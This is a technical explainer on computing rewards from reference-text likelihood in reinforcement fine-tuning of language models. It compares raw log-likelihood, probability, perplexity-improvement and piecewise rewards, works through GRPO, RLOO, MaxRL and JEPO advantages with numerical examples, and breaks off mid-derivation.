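# Unbounded log-likelihood rewards and bounded piecewise rewards in reinforcement fine-tuning, and how each affects the reading of training curves

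## How a reward is computed from the likelihood of a reference text

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model produces outputs, a procedure assigns each one a number called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable. In mathematics and programming, the procedure is usually a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. No such program exists for a proof written in prose or for the next chapter of a novel.

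There is often a good text to compare with, called the reference text, such as the published proof or the chapter the novelist actually wrote. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used reference texts to compute rewards. The model writes some reasoning, and a language model computes how probable the reference text is after that reasoning. Reasoning that raises the probability gets a higher reward, so nobody has to write a checker or grade the reasoning.

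A developer can use the log-likelihood directly as the reward (a raw reward), or set a few thresholds by hand and assign a fixed reward to each range they define (a piecewise reward). The choice affects both what the model learns and how much anyone can tell from the training curve, which is usually a plot of the average reward against training steps.

### One prompt, one group, one update

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain the basic step with a model that attempts one maths problem eight times. The model learns only if some attempts are right and others are wrong, because it needs both successes to imitate and failures to move away from. Training therefore compares samples for the same prompt, which together form a group. A sample's reward relative to the rest of its group is its advantage.

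Rewards built from a reference text go through the same comparison. Suppose the model writes four pieces of reasoning for one prompt, and they earn −40, −42, −44 and −54. (Negative numbers like these are normal for log-likelihoods, which come below.) Write $x$ for the prompt, $z_i$ for the $i$-th piece of reasoning, $G$ for the size of the group, $A_i$ for the advantage and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The optimiser then moves the parameters along

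$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x).$$

Each gradient in the sum points in the direction that makes that piece of reasoning more probable. The update moves the model in that direction if the advantage $A_i$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how far. Full implementations add safeguards against large steps, but the reward still affects the update through $A_i$.

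Two formulas for the advantage are common. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, which *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends for language models, subtracts from each reward $R_i$ the mean of the other rewards in the group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

In the example, the other three samples average −46.67, so the first sample's advantage is +6.67. The remaining advantages are +4, +1.33 and −12. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving a sample out of its own average makes the subtracted number independent of that sample, so the estimated update stays correct on average. The subtraction reduces noise in the estimate.

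Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The same four rewards have a mean of −45 and a standard deviation of about 5.39, which gives +0.93, +0.56, +0.19 and −1.67.

Bay and Yearick prove that subtracting the group mean gives exactly the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The only difference that matters between GRPO and RLOO is therefore that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten makes the RLOO advantages ten times larger but leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025)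 points out, it also gives extra weight to questions whose rewards hardly vary, because GRPO divides their small differences by a small number.

Adding the same constant to every reward in a group changes neither kind of advantage, which matters a good deal for rewards that measure improvement.

### Log-likelihood, perplexity and the scorer

The scorer is the language model that computes how likely the reference text is. Let the reference text $y$ consist of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The scorer gives each token a probability in view of everything before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product:

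$$p(y \mid x,z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}).$$

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of this product, or equivalently the sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. It is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat means the text has become about 2.72 times as probable.

Take a reference text of three tokens to which the scorer gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The text as a whole has probability 0.0125 and log-likelihood −4.38, or −1.46 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-likelihood per token,

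$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x,z) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(y \mid x,z)\Big),$$

and here it comes to 4.31. Roughly, the scorer was as uncertain at each step as if it had to choose among 4.31 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfectly predicted text has a perplexity of 1.

A single pass through the scorer gives the probability of every token in the reference text, so the model in training doesn't have to generate an answer. The reference text takes the place of the answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, cut off the model's output at the marker that opens the answer and score the reference text from there. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps whatever the model wrote before its boxed final answer and puts the correct answer in the box.

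Which model should be the scorer? Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the model in training. The reward then depends on the parameters in two ways, and the gradient of the expected log-likelihood has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\big].$$

The first term is the reinforcement update, where in practice an advantage replaces the log-likelihood. The second term trains the model directly to predict the reference text after the reasoning. It is similar to supervised fine-tuning, which in these experiments trains a model to predict the reference text without reasoning first. With this kind of scorer, the reward can therefore rise because the model has become better at predicting reference texts, even if the reasoning has not improved.

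Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, score the reference text with a copy of the model that they freeze at the start of training, so only the reasoning can change the reward. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a scorer that shares its parameters with the model being trained, but they treat the reward as a constant and apply gradients only to the reasoning tokens.

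### Rewards from the answer's probability

The starting point is a binary correctness reward. The model writes an answer after its reasoning, and the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give this formula in their comparison, but in their runs a correct answer earned 100, a wrong answer in the right format earned 10, and an answer that the checker could not parse earned 0.

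The probability reward leaves out the sampling of an answer and uses the probability of the reference text itself:

$$R_{\text{prob}} = p(y \mid x,z).$$

The probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning is the average that the binary reward would reach if the model sampled endless answers after the same reasoning. The two rewards therefore have the same expected value, but the probability version has less noise. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this argument assumes a unique answer string and exact matching. The assumption fails for a maths answer that can be written as either 1/2 or 0.5.

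One can also average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$R_{\text{avgprob}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,z,y_{<t}).$$

For the three-token text, the product of the token probabilities is 0.0125 and their average is 0.283. The RLPR method builds on this average and, according to the survey, also subtracts a score computed without the reasoning and clips the difference.

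The log-likelihood reward is $\log p(y \mid x,z)$, and the per-token version divides it by the reference length $T$. All samples in a group are scored against the same reference text, so the division only rescales their rewards by a common factor. GRPO cancels this rescaling, so its advantages are the same for both versions. RLOO does not cancel it, so long reference texts weigh more than short ones without the division. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use RLOO, so they can test the two versions as separate rewards.

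Their comparison also includes JEPO, which scores the group as a whole by the logarithm of the average probability:

$$R(z_1,\dots,z_G) = \log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} p(y \mid x,z_i).$$

A sample's advantage is the difference between JEPO's estimate computed with all the samples and the same estimate computed without that one. JEPO uses this estimate because it comes closer than plain log-likelihood, which tends to understate how well a reasoning model predicts the reference text. The probability the model gives the text is an average over all the reasoning it might write. Plain log-likelihood averages the logarithms instead, and that average is never larger than the logarithm of the average probability.

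### Improvement over no reasoning

A log-likelihood of −40 doesn't tell anyone whether the reasoning was any use. The scorer might have reached −38 with no reasoning at all. Several designs therefore score the reference text twice, with and without the reasoning, and reward the difference:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x,z) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, divides this gain by the number of tokens and uses the result to test how well models forecast the rest of an equation in a physics or mathematics paper. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use the gain for each next token as a training reward on ordinary documents. A positive reward means that the token was more probable with the reasoning than under the comparison model without it.

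Training on the gain gives the same advantages as training on the plain log-likelihood, although the logged rewards differ. The second term doesn't depend on the reasoning, so it is the same for every sample in the group, and subtracting the same constant from every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compute the second term, the no-reasoning score, with a lagged copy of the model. After each step, the copy's parameters become a weighted average of their old values (99.9 percent) and the current model's (0.1 percent). They argue that a frozen copy would end up too far from the model, and that a copy without lag would push the reward toward zero and encourage degenerate strategies. But their advantage is the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, and the copy's score is the same for all the reasoning sampled at one position, so by their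 formulas it cancels out of the update. The lag shifts the training curve but seems unlikely to affect what the model learns.

Once the reward has a threshold or a cap, the score without reasoning affects what the model learns. Gains are measured from that score, so it helps determine whether a gain reaches the threshold or cap.

### The two options in the story-planning reward

Gurung and Lapata's reward has both a raw and a piecewise form. They call it Verified Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement, or VR-CLI. The prompt $x$ holds information about a novel: a sketch of the whole plot, a summary so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model reasons about this material and ends with a detailed plan $a$ for the next chapter. The reference text $y$ is the chapter that the novelist published. The frozen scorer sees the plan, without the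 reasoning that led up to it, and the improvement is the percentage by which the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity:

$$I(x,y,a) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x,a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)\times 100.$$

Because the scorer never changes, the perplexity without a plan needs computing only once per chapter, before training starts.

The first option uses the raw value of $I$ as the reward, "bounded by 0 when necessary", as Gurung and Lapata describe it. The second uses thresholds to map $I$ to one of a few fixed rewards. Gurung and Lapata chose the second for their experiment, with thresholds at 0.05, 1 and 2 percent. The last column below converts these thresholds into log-likelihood for a chapter of 2,453 tokens, the average length in their training set.

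| Improvement $I$ | Reward | Gain in log-likelihood over the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05% | 0 | below 1.2 nats |
| 0.05% to below 1% | 0.5 | 1.2 to 24.7 nats |
| 1% to below 2% | 0.9 | 24.7 to 49.6 nats |
| 2% or more | 1 | 49.6 nats or more |

The percentages are tiny because perplexity is an average per token, but they compound over a whole chapter. A plan that just reaches the lowest threshold makes the average chapter about 3.4 times as probable, and one that reaches the top threshold makes it more than $10^{21}$ times as probable.

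Gurung and Lapata use the schedule because they found that it helped keep training runs consistent. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model's plans made perplexity slightly worse, by 0.06 percent on average, and large improvements were rare. The reward of 0.5 for a very small improvement gives the model something to learn from at that stage, and the higher rewards keep some incentive to improve further.

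Training uses GRPO with 16 samples per prompt. With the raw option and no floor, the perplexity without a plan would cancel here too, because it is the same divisor for every sample of a prompt and GRPO removes a common scale. The advantages would be the same as if the reward were minus the perplexity with the plan.

### What "unbounded" means

Log-likelihood rewards have an upper limit but no lower limit, although people call them unbounded. The table lists the limits of each reward and its value for the three-token text. The values for the improvement rewards assume that, without the reasoning, the scorer gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.05, which makes a log-likelihood of −5.77 and a perplexity of 6.84.

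| Reward | Value in the example | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.0125 | 0 | 1 |
| Average token probability | 0.283 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood | −4.38 | no limit | 0 |
| Log-likelihood per token | −1.46 | no limit | 0 |
| Gain in log-likelihood | 1.39 | no limit | 5.77 for this text |
| Percentage improvement in perplexity | 37.0 | no limit | 85.4 for this text, always below 100 |
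| The same with a floor at 0 | 37.0 | 0 | 85.4 for this text, always below 100 |
| VR-CLI, piecewise | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A log-likelihood has a maximum of zero, reached when the scorer predicts the text with certainty, and has no lower bound. One token with a probability of one in a billion contributes −20.7 nats, and dividing by the length of the text shrinks that contribution without limiting it. In practice, a scorer almost never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the reward stays finite, but its lowest value is not known in advance.

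The gain in log-likelihood also has no lower bound. Its upper bound is different for each text, so there is no useful upper bound across a dataset. At best, the reasoning makes the reference text certain, and the gain then equals $-\log p(y \mid x)$, the text's negative log-likelihood without reasoning. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests, an untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged about −4.2 nats per token on short maths answers and −1.3 on written proofs. If we take those rates as a rough guide to the score without reasoning, the gain could reach about 21 nats for a five-token answer and nearly 390 for a 300-token proof.

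Percentage improvement in perplexity is lopsided in another way. If $\delta$ is the gain in log-likelihood per token, then

$$I = 100\,(1 - e^{-\delta}).$$

This reward is almost linear near zero, where a gain of 0.01 nats per token is an improvement of about 1 percent. For larger changes, a loss lowers the score much more than an equal gain raises it. A gain of 3 nats per token scores +95, while a loss of 3 nats per token scores about −1,909. Reasoning that doubles the perplexity scores −100, and reasoning that multiplies it by ten scores −900. No reasoning can earn an equally large positive score, because the maximum is $100\,(1 - 1/\text{PPL}(y \mid x))$, which is always below 100.

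VR-CLI's optional floor counts every negative improvement as zero, which bounds the "raw" reward between 0 and 100. Unlike the piecewise version, this reward still distinguishes a 3 percent improvement from a 10 percent one.

A designer can also bound the log-likelihood of each token. Ranard found that a few badly predicted tokens could dominate the raw average, so his main score counts any token log-likelihood below −2 (a probability under about 13.5 percent) as exactly −2. Only differences above −2 therefore affect the score, and the average over a text always lies between −2 and 0.

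## Theory: what thresholds discard and what the logarithm keeps

A reward affects training only through the advantages, which depend only on how rewards differ within a group. We can therefore compare a piecewise reward with a raw one by computing both for the same group of samples and checking which differences between samples remain under the piecewise reward.

### Three groups of eight plans

The piecewise version of VR-CLI gives rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, with thresholds at 0.05, 1 and 2 percent. The examples below use made-up improvements and groups of eight plans, half as many as Gurung and Lapata sampled. They all use GRPO advantages.

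In the low group, every plan falls short of 0.05 percent. The group averages −0.06 percent, the same average Gurung and Lapata measured before training, so groups like this are probably common early in training.

| Improvement (%) | Piecewise advantage | Raw advantage | Raw advantage with a floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| −0.14 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.67 |
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
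| −0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| −0.02 | 0 | +0.44 | −0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0 | +0.78 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.33 |
| 0.04 | 0 | +1.11 | +2.00 |

With thresholds, all eight plans earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The raw reward still ranks them, and its small differences add up over a chapter of 2,453 tokens. The best plan beats the worst by 6.9 nats, which means the published chapter is about 950 times as probable under the best plan as under the worst.

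In the last column, negative improvements count as zero. The plans at −0.24 and −0.02 are then discouraged equally, although the plan at −0.02 is better than the group's average and the unfloored reward would reinforce it. If all eight improvements were negative, the floored reward would be 0 for every plan, and this group too would provide no training signal.

In the high group, the improvements are 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0 percent. Every plan gets a reward of 1, so the piecewise advantages are again all zero. The raw advantages range from −1.34 for the plan at 2.1 percent to +1.90 for the plan at 5.0 percent, so the model can keep learning which plans help most.

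When all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO's formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementations and sets the advantages to zero in this case. *BV-Blend* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which gives zero as well. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the gradient that comes from the reward is then exactly zero, so only the KL penalty remains, if there is one. (A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. Gurung and Lapata gave theirs a weight of one in a million, so it would hardly move the model either.)

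*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual training curves, loss and accuracy, look stable even when updates have stopped having any effect. A piecewise VR-CLI curve has the same weakness, because a group with an average reward of 1 might contain eight plans at 2.1 percent or eight plans spread between 2 and 5 percent. One remedy is to log the share of prompts whose rewards vary at all, a quantity *SCOPE-RL* defines for this purpose.

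If each plan had a 10 percent chance of reaching the lowest threshold, independently of the others, all rewards would be zero in 43 percent of groups of eight and 19 percent of groups of 16. Gurung and Lapata found that more samples per prompt improved results, even after allowing for the extra computation, and they suspect that the higher chance of a non-zero reward is the reason. These figures are consistent with that explanation, but larger groups also give less noisy updates, which could also have improved results.

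Getting stuck at 1 was probably rarer in their experiment. On the test books, their trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 0.60 and 1.68 percent depending on the genre, below the top threshold. But the model learns nothing from equal rewards at any level. For example, eight plans between 0.05 and 1 percent all earn 0.5.

The mixed group has plans at every level.

| Improvement (%) | Piecewise reward | Piecewise advantage | Raw advantage |
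|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −1.46 | −1.07 |
| 0.04 | 0 | −1.46 | −0.79 |
| 0.06 | 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| 1.01 | 0.9 | +0.93 | +0.01 |
| 2.10 | 1 | +1.19 | +0.91 |
| 3.60 | 1 | +1.19 | +2.15 |

Here the piecewise reward does provide a training signal. It never ranks a worse plan above a better one, but it can give unequal plans the same reward, and the sizes of its steps are odd. For the average chapter, plans at 0.06 and 0.99 percent differ by about 23 nats but earn the same reward. Plans at 0.99 and 1.01 percent differ by only about half a nat, but their rewards differ by 0.4, enough to turn a slight push down into a strong push up.

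A trainer can keep the thresholds and still get a training signal from a stuck group by adding artificial samples. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that if every real sample in a group earned 1, adding samples with a reward of 0 gives the real ones a positive advantage, which grows with the number of zeros. But every real sample gets the same advantage, so in the high group, the plan at 2.1 percent would get as much reinforcement as the plan at 5.0 percent. The paper also warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

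Another fix is to reward ranks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method called NOVER that converts the perplexity of the reference text into a ranking within the group. Ranks keep the order of the plans in all three groups and discard only the distances between them.

All of this assumes that differences in score carry information, and sometimes they don't. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) took the scores of learned reward models, which were noisy estimates of quality, and sorted them into a few levels, with thresholds based on how uncertain each model was. Training on the levels was never significantly worse than training on the raw scores and was often much better. A frozen scorer gives the same plan the same score every time, so small differences between its scores are not random, but they may still have little to do with how good the plans are.

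### Long texts and vanishing probabilities

Thresholds can erase the differences between samples, and so can leaving out the logarithm, which does the most harm when the reference text is long.

Suppose a scorer gives each token of a 200-token reference text a probability of 0.50 after one piece of reasoning and 0.55 after a better one. The log-likelihood rises from −138.6 to −119.6, a gain of about 19 nats. The probability of the whole text rises from $6.2\times10^{-61}$ to $1.2\times10^{-52}$. The text becomes nearly 200 million times as probable, but a reward equal to its probability would rise by only about $10^{-52}$.

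RLOO does not rescale the rewards, so its advantages are just as small. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that the size of the gradient scales with the standard deviation of the rewards if the trainer only subtracts the mean. For this reason, Kwiatkowski and colleagues expected the probability reward to fail on long answers. They expected it to behave much like the log-likelihood where the model already has a reasonable chance of producing the answer.

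With exact arithmetic, dividing by the group's standard deviation would remove the scale and give advantages of ordinary size. But actual implementations add a small constant to the denominator. If that constant is $10^{-6}$, for example, it is far larger than a standard deviation of $10^{-52}$, and the advantages stay near $10^{-46}$. The rewards may also be too small for the computer to store. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so both probabilities become zero and the group's rewards appear equal.

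A careful programmer could get around this by subtracting the group's highest log-likelihood from all the others before converting them to probabilities. That multiplies every probability by the same factor, which GRPO then cancels. What the division cannot restore is the balance between the samples. Take again the four pieces of reasoning that earned log-likelihoods of −40, −42, −44 and −54:

| Log-likelihood | Probability relative to the best | GRPO advantage, log-likelihood reward | GRPO advantage, probability reward |
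|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 1 | +0.93 | +1.72 |
| −42 | 0.135 | +0.56 | −0.37 |
| −44 | 0.018 | +0.19 | −0.65 |
| −54 | 0.0000008 | −1.67 | −0.70 |

When the reward is the probability, training reinforces only the best sample. It pushes down the sample at −42, although that sample is far better than the one at −54, and gives the samples at −44 and −54 almost the same reward. The log-likelihood reward separates these samples clearly, but it also reacts strongly to the one very bad sample.

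Averaging the token probabilities keeps the reward from vanishing. In the 200-token example, it rises from 0.50 to 0.55. But the average gives rare tokens little weight. Raising one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.010 changes the average as much as raising another's from 0.500 to 0.509, whereas the log-likelihood rises by 2.3 nats in the first case and 0.018 in the second.

Vanishing probabilities aren't a problem for VR-CLI, with or without thresholds, because perplexity is computed from the average log-likelihood per token. In the 200-token example, perplexity falls from 2 to 1.82, an improvement of 9.1 percent. A piecewise reward can therefore handle long texts, but it still discards all variation between its thresholds.

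### Why the logarithm gives hard prompts more weight

The logarithm also changes how much each prompt contributes to training. For any probability $p$ that depends on the model's parameters, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the log-likelihood by the same amount as raising it from 0.5 to 1, even though the second increase in probability is fifty times larger.

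*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this identity a training method, MaxRL, for tasks where a program can mark each attempt right or wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt at a given prompt succeeds. The expected binary reward is $p$, so ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla p$. When we train a classifier or a language model on known answers, we instead maximise the log-likelihood, and so follow $\nabla \log p$. The paper argues that reinforcement learning uses $p$ only because correct attempts have to be found by sampling, and that $\log p$ is the better objective in principle.

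To show what ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out, it expands the logarithm as a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail. One minus that is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. Taking gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k .$$

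Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the $k=1$ term of the series $\nabla \log p = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{1}{k} \nabla \text{pass@}k$. The gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, so dividing by $k$ gives a geometric series that sums to $\nabla p/p$. The first term supplies half of this total for a prompt with $p=0.5$, but only one percent for a prompt with $p=0.01$.

Nobody can compute infinitely many terms, but there is a simple way to estimate a good part of the sum. The gradient of $\log p$ equals the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the successful attempts alone, an identity that *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) also uses. So MaxRL samples $N$ attempts, adds up the gradients of the $K$ that succeed, and divides by $K$ where ordinary reinforcement learning divides by $N$. If none succeeds, the prompt contributes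 nothing. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$, so on average the estimate is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p,$$

which is exactly the series cut off after $N$ terms. More samples therefore bring the objective itself closer to the log-likelihood, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise.

The methods differ in the weight they put on $\nabla p$. The formulas come from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* and are evaluated here at four success rates.

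| Method | Weight | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Log-likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives hard prompts some of the extra weight that a log-likelihood objective would, but it also gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always gets right. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why GRPO can make a model's answers less varied. In the paper's experiments, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO.

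If the model could reach $p=1$ on every prompt, both objectives would have the same optimum. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025) proves this for exact matching. The logarithm's extra weight on hard prompts still affects training before the model reaches that optimum, and it affects the final result when the model can't solve everything and has to trade some prompts against others. This extra weight can be harmful when a prompt is hard because its reference answer is wrong, since $1/p$ then gives the bad data a large weight.

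The argument doesn't carry over unchanged to rewards from a reference text. MaxRL assumes a binary reward, as its paper acknowledges, and for a proof or a chapter "success" would mean reproducing the reference text word for word, which no practical number of samples would achieve. A log-likelihood reward avoids this by directly computing the probability of the reference text after each piece of reasoning. The factor $1/p$ then appears in the differences between samples, because the difference between the logarithms of two close probabilities is roughly the difference between the probabilities divided by $p$.

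That factor remains in the RLOO update but largely cancels in GRPO, because all the samples in a group share it. Probability and log-likelihood rewards therefore give almost the same GRPO advantages when the likelihoods within a group are close. The advantages diverge when the log-likelihoods differ by several nats, as in the example with −40 and −54. Such differences arise easily on long texts.

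### The two terms when the scorer is the model in training

If the scorer is the model in training, the gradient of the expected log-likelihood has a second term, which works like supervised fine-tuning on the reference text. To see where it comes from, write the expected log-likelihood as a sum over all possible pieces of reasoning:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z).$$

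Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two sums. One is already an average over sampled reasoning, and replacing $\nabla\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ turns the other into one. The reasoning term is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$, and the prediction term is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$.

In the reasoning term, the trainer may subtract any number $c$ that doesn't depend on the sample, such as the average of the other rewards. This changes nothing on average, because

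$$\mathbb{E}_z[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)] = \sum_z\nabla\pi_\theta(z\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

That is why advantages can replace rewards there. The prediction term has no advantage, so it weights every sample equally. Even if all the samples in a group have the same log-likelihood and the reasoning term is zero, the model still learns to predict the text.

The probability reward leads to a different balance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive its gradient for their method, VeriFree:

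$$\nabla J_{\text{prob}} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\big].$$

Now both terms carry the probability of the reference answer as a weight. Zhou and colleagues think this is an advantage. In their example, the model's reasoning ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The log-likelihood objective trains the model to answer 6 anyway, which teaches it that the answer needn't follow from the reasoning. The flawed reasoning makes the answer 6 improbable, so the probability reward gives that sample little weight. They hypothesize that this is why log-likelihood methods did worse in earlier work.

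The objection is serious for short answers, but for long texts the same weight removes the supervised prediction term altogether. With a probability of $10^{-52}$, the model learns neither to reason nor to predict. Normalising the advantages doesn't restore the prediction term, because VeriFree weights that term by the probability itself and uses the advantage only for the reasoning.

With a frozen scorer, as in VR-CLI, the prediction term is zero because training doesn't change the scorer's parameters. The reasoning term is then the whole gradient for VR-CLI's purpose, which is to train a planner for a fixed story writer. Tang and colleagues see the lack of a prediction term as a shortcoming, because VR-CLI's update resembles only the reasoning half of theirs and so only partially improves the likelihood of the reference text. This is true of the likelihood under the trained model, but not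 under the fixed story writer.

Tang and colleagues tune the weight of the prediction term. Weights between 0 and 0.01 worked for short answers, while longer answers and proofs needed a weight of about 1. So supervised learning is a large part of their method on long texts.

### JEPO's multi-sample bound

The expected log-likelihood tends to understate how well a reasoning model predicts the reference text. The reason is Jensen's inequality:

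$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\,[\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\,[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)].$$

The two sides are equal only if every piece of reasoning the model might write predicts the text equally well. JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities of $n$ samples before taking the logarithm. The expected value of that logarithm is a lower bound on the left-hand side. With $n=1$, the bound is the plain log-likelihood. The bound never falls as $n$ grows, and it approaches the left-hand side under mild conditions.

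For example, suppose half of the model's reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.001. The model's true probability of the answer is about 0.45, with a logarithm of −0.80. The plain log-likelihood averages −3.51 because the bad half lowers the average so much. With two samples the bound is −2.15, and with four it is −1.21. A model that often reasons well and sometimes badly therefore looks much worse under the plain log-likelihood than it is.

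The bound also changes how credit is divided among samples. For four samples with log-likelihoods of −40, −42, −44 and −54, JEPO's leave-one-out advantages are +1.73, −0.16, −0.27 and −0.29, while RLOO on the plain log-likelihoods gives +6.67, +4, +1.33 and −12. JEPO limits how negative an advantage can be, because removing one sample from a group of $n$ raises the average probability by at most a factor of $n/(n-1)$. For four samples, the limit is −0.29. But JEPO also pushes down the sample at −42, much as a probability reward would. It shares that reward's preference for the best sample, but its advantages don't vanish when all the probabilities are tiny.

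There is no such limit on the positive side, and Tang and colleagues note that JEPO's advantages vary more widely than those from a binary reward. They divide the advantages by their standard deviation and then clip them between −1 and 1, so this log-likelihood method does bound the advantage, though not the reward.

JEPO's prediction term changes as well. Its gradient is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_i)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_j)}.$$

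In the four-sample example the weights are about 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 and almost nothing. This partly answers the objection about the apples, since reasoning that makes the reference answer improbable gets little weight if the group also contains better reasoning. The weights always add up to one, so the term doesn't vanish on long texts. But if all the reasoning in a group is flawed, the model still learns to produce the reference answer after it.

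Dividing the log-likelihood by the length of the text is harmless for GRPO with a plain log-likelihood reward, but not for JEPO. JEPO turns log-likelihoods back into probabilities before averaging them, so the division changes the samples' relative weights. For a text of 200 tokens, log-likelihoods of −40 and −54 become −0.20 and −0.27, which gives the best and worst samples nearly equal weights. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO does not work well on proofs with this normalisation.

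## Theory: how extreme rewards affect the update, and the case for bounds

A raw reward keeps the differences that thresholds erase, but it has no lower limit, so one very bad sample can score far below the rest of its group. The amount of damage depends on how the trainer computes the advantages.

### One extreme sample in a group

Suppose one sample in a group of $G$ has reward $R$ and all the others have reward 0. The mean is $R/G$ and the variance is

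$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\left(R-\frac{R}{G}\right)^2+(G-1)\left(\frac{R}{G}\right)^2\right]=\frac{(G-1)R^2}{G^2}.$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is $|R|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. For a positive $R$, the extreme sample's advantage is therefore

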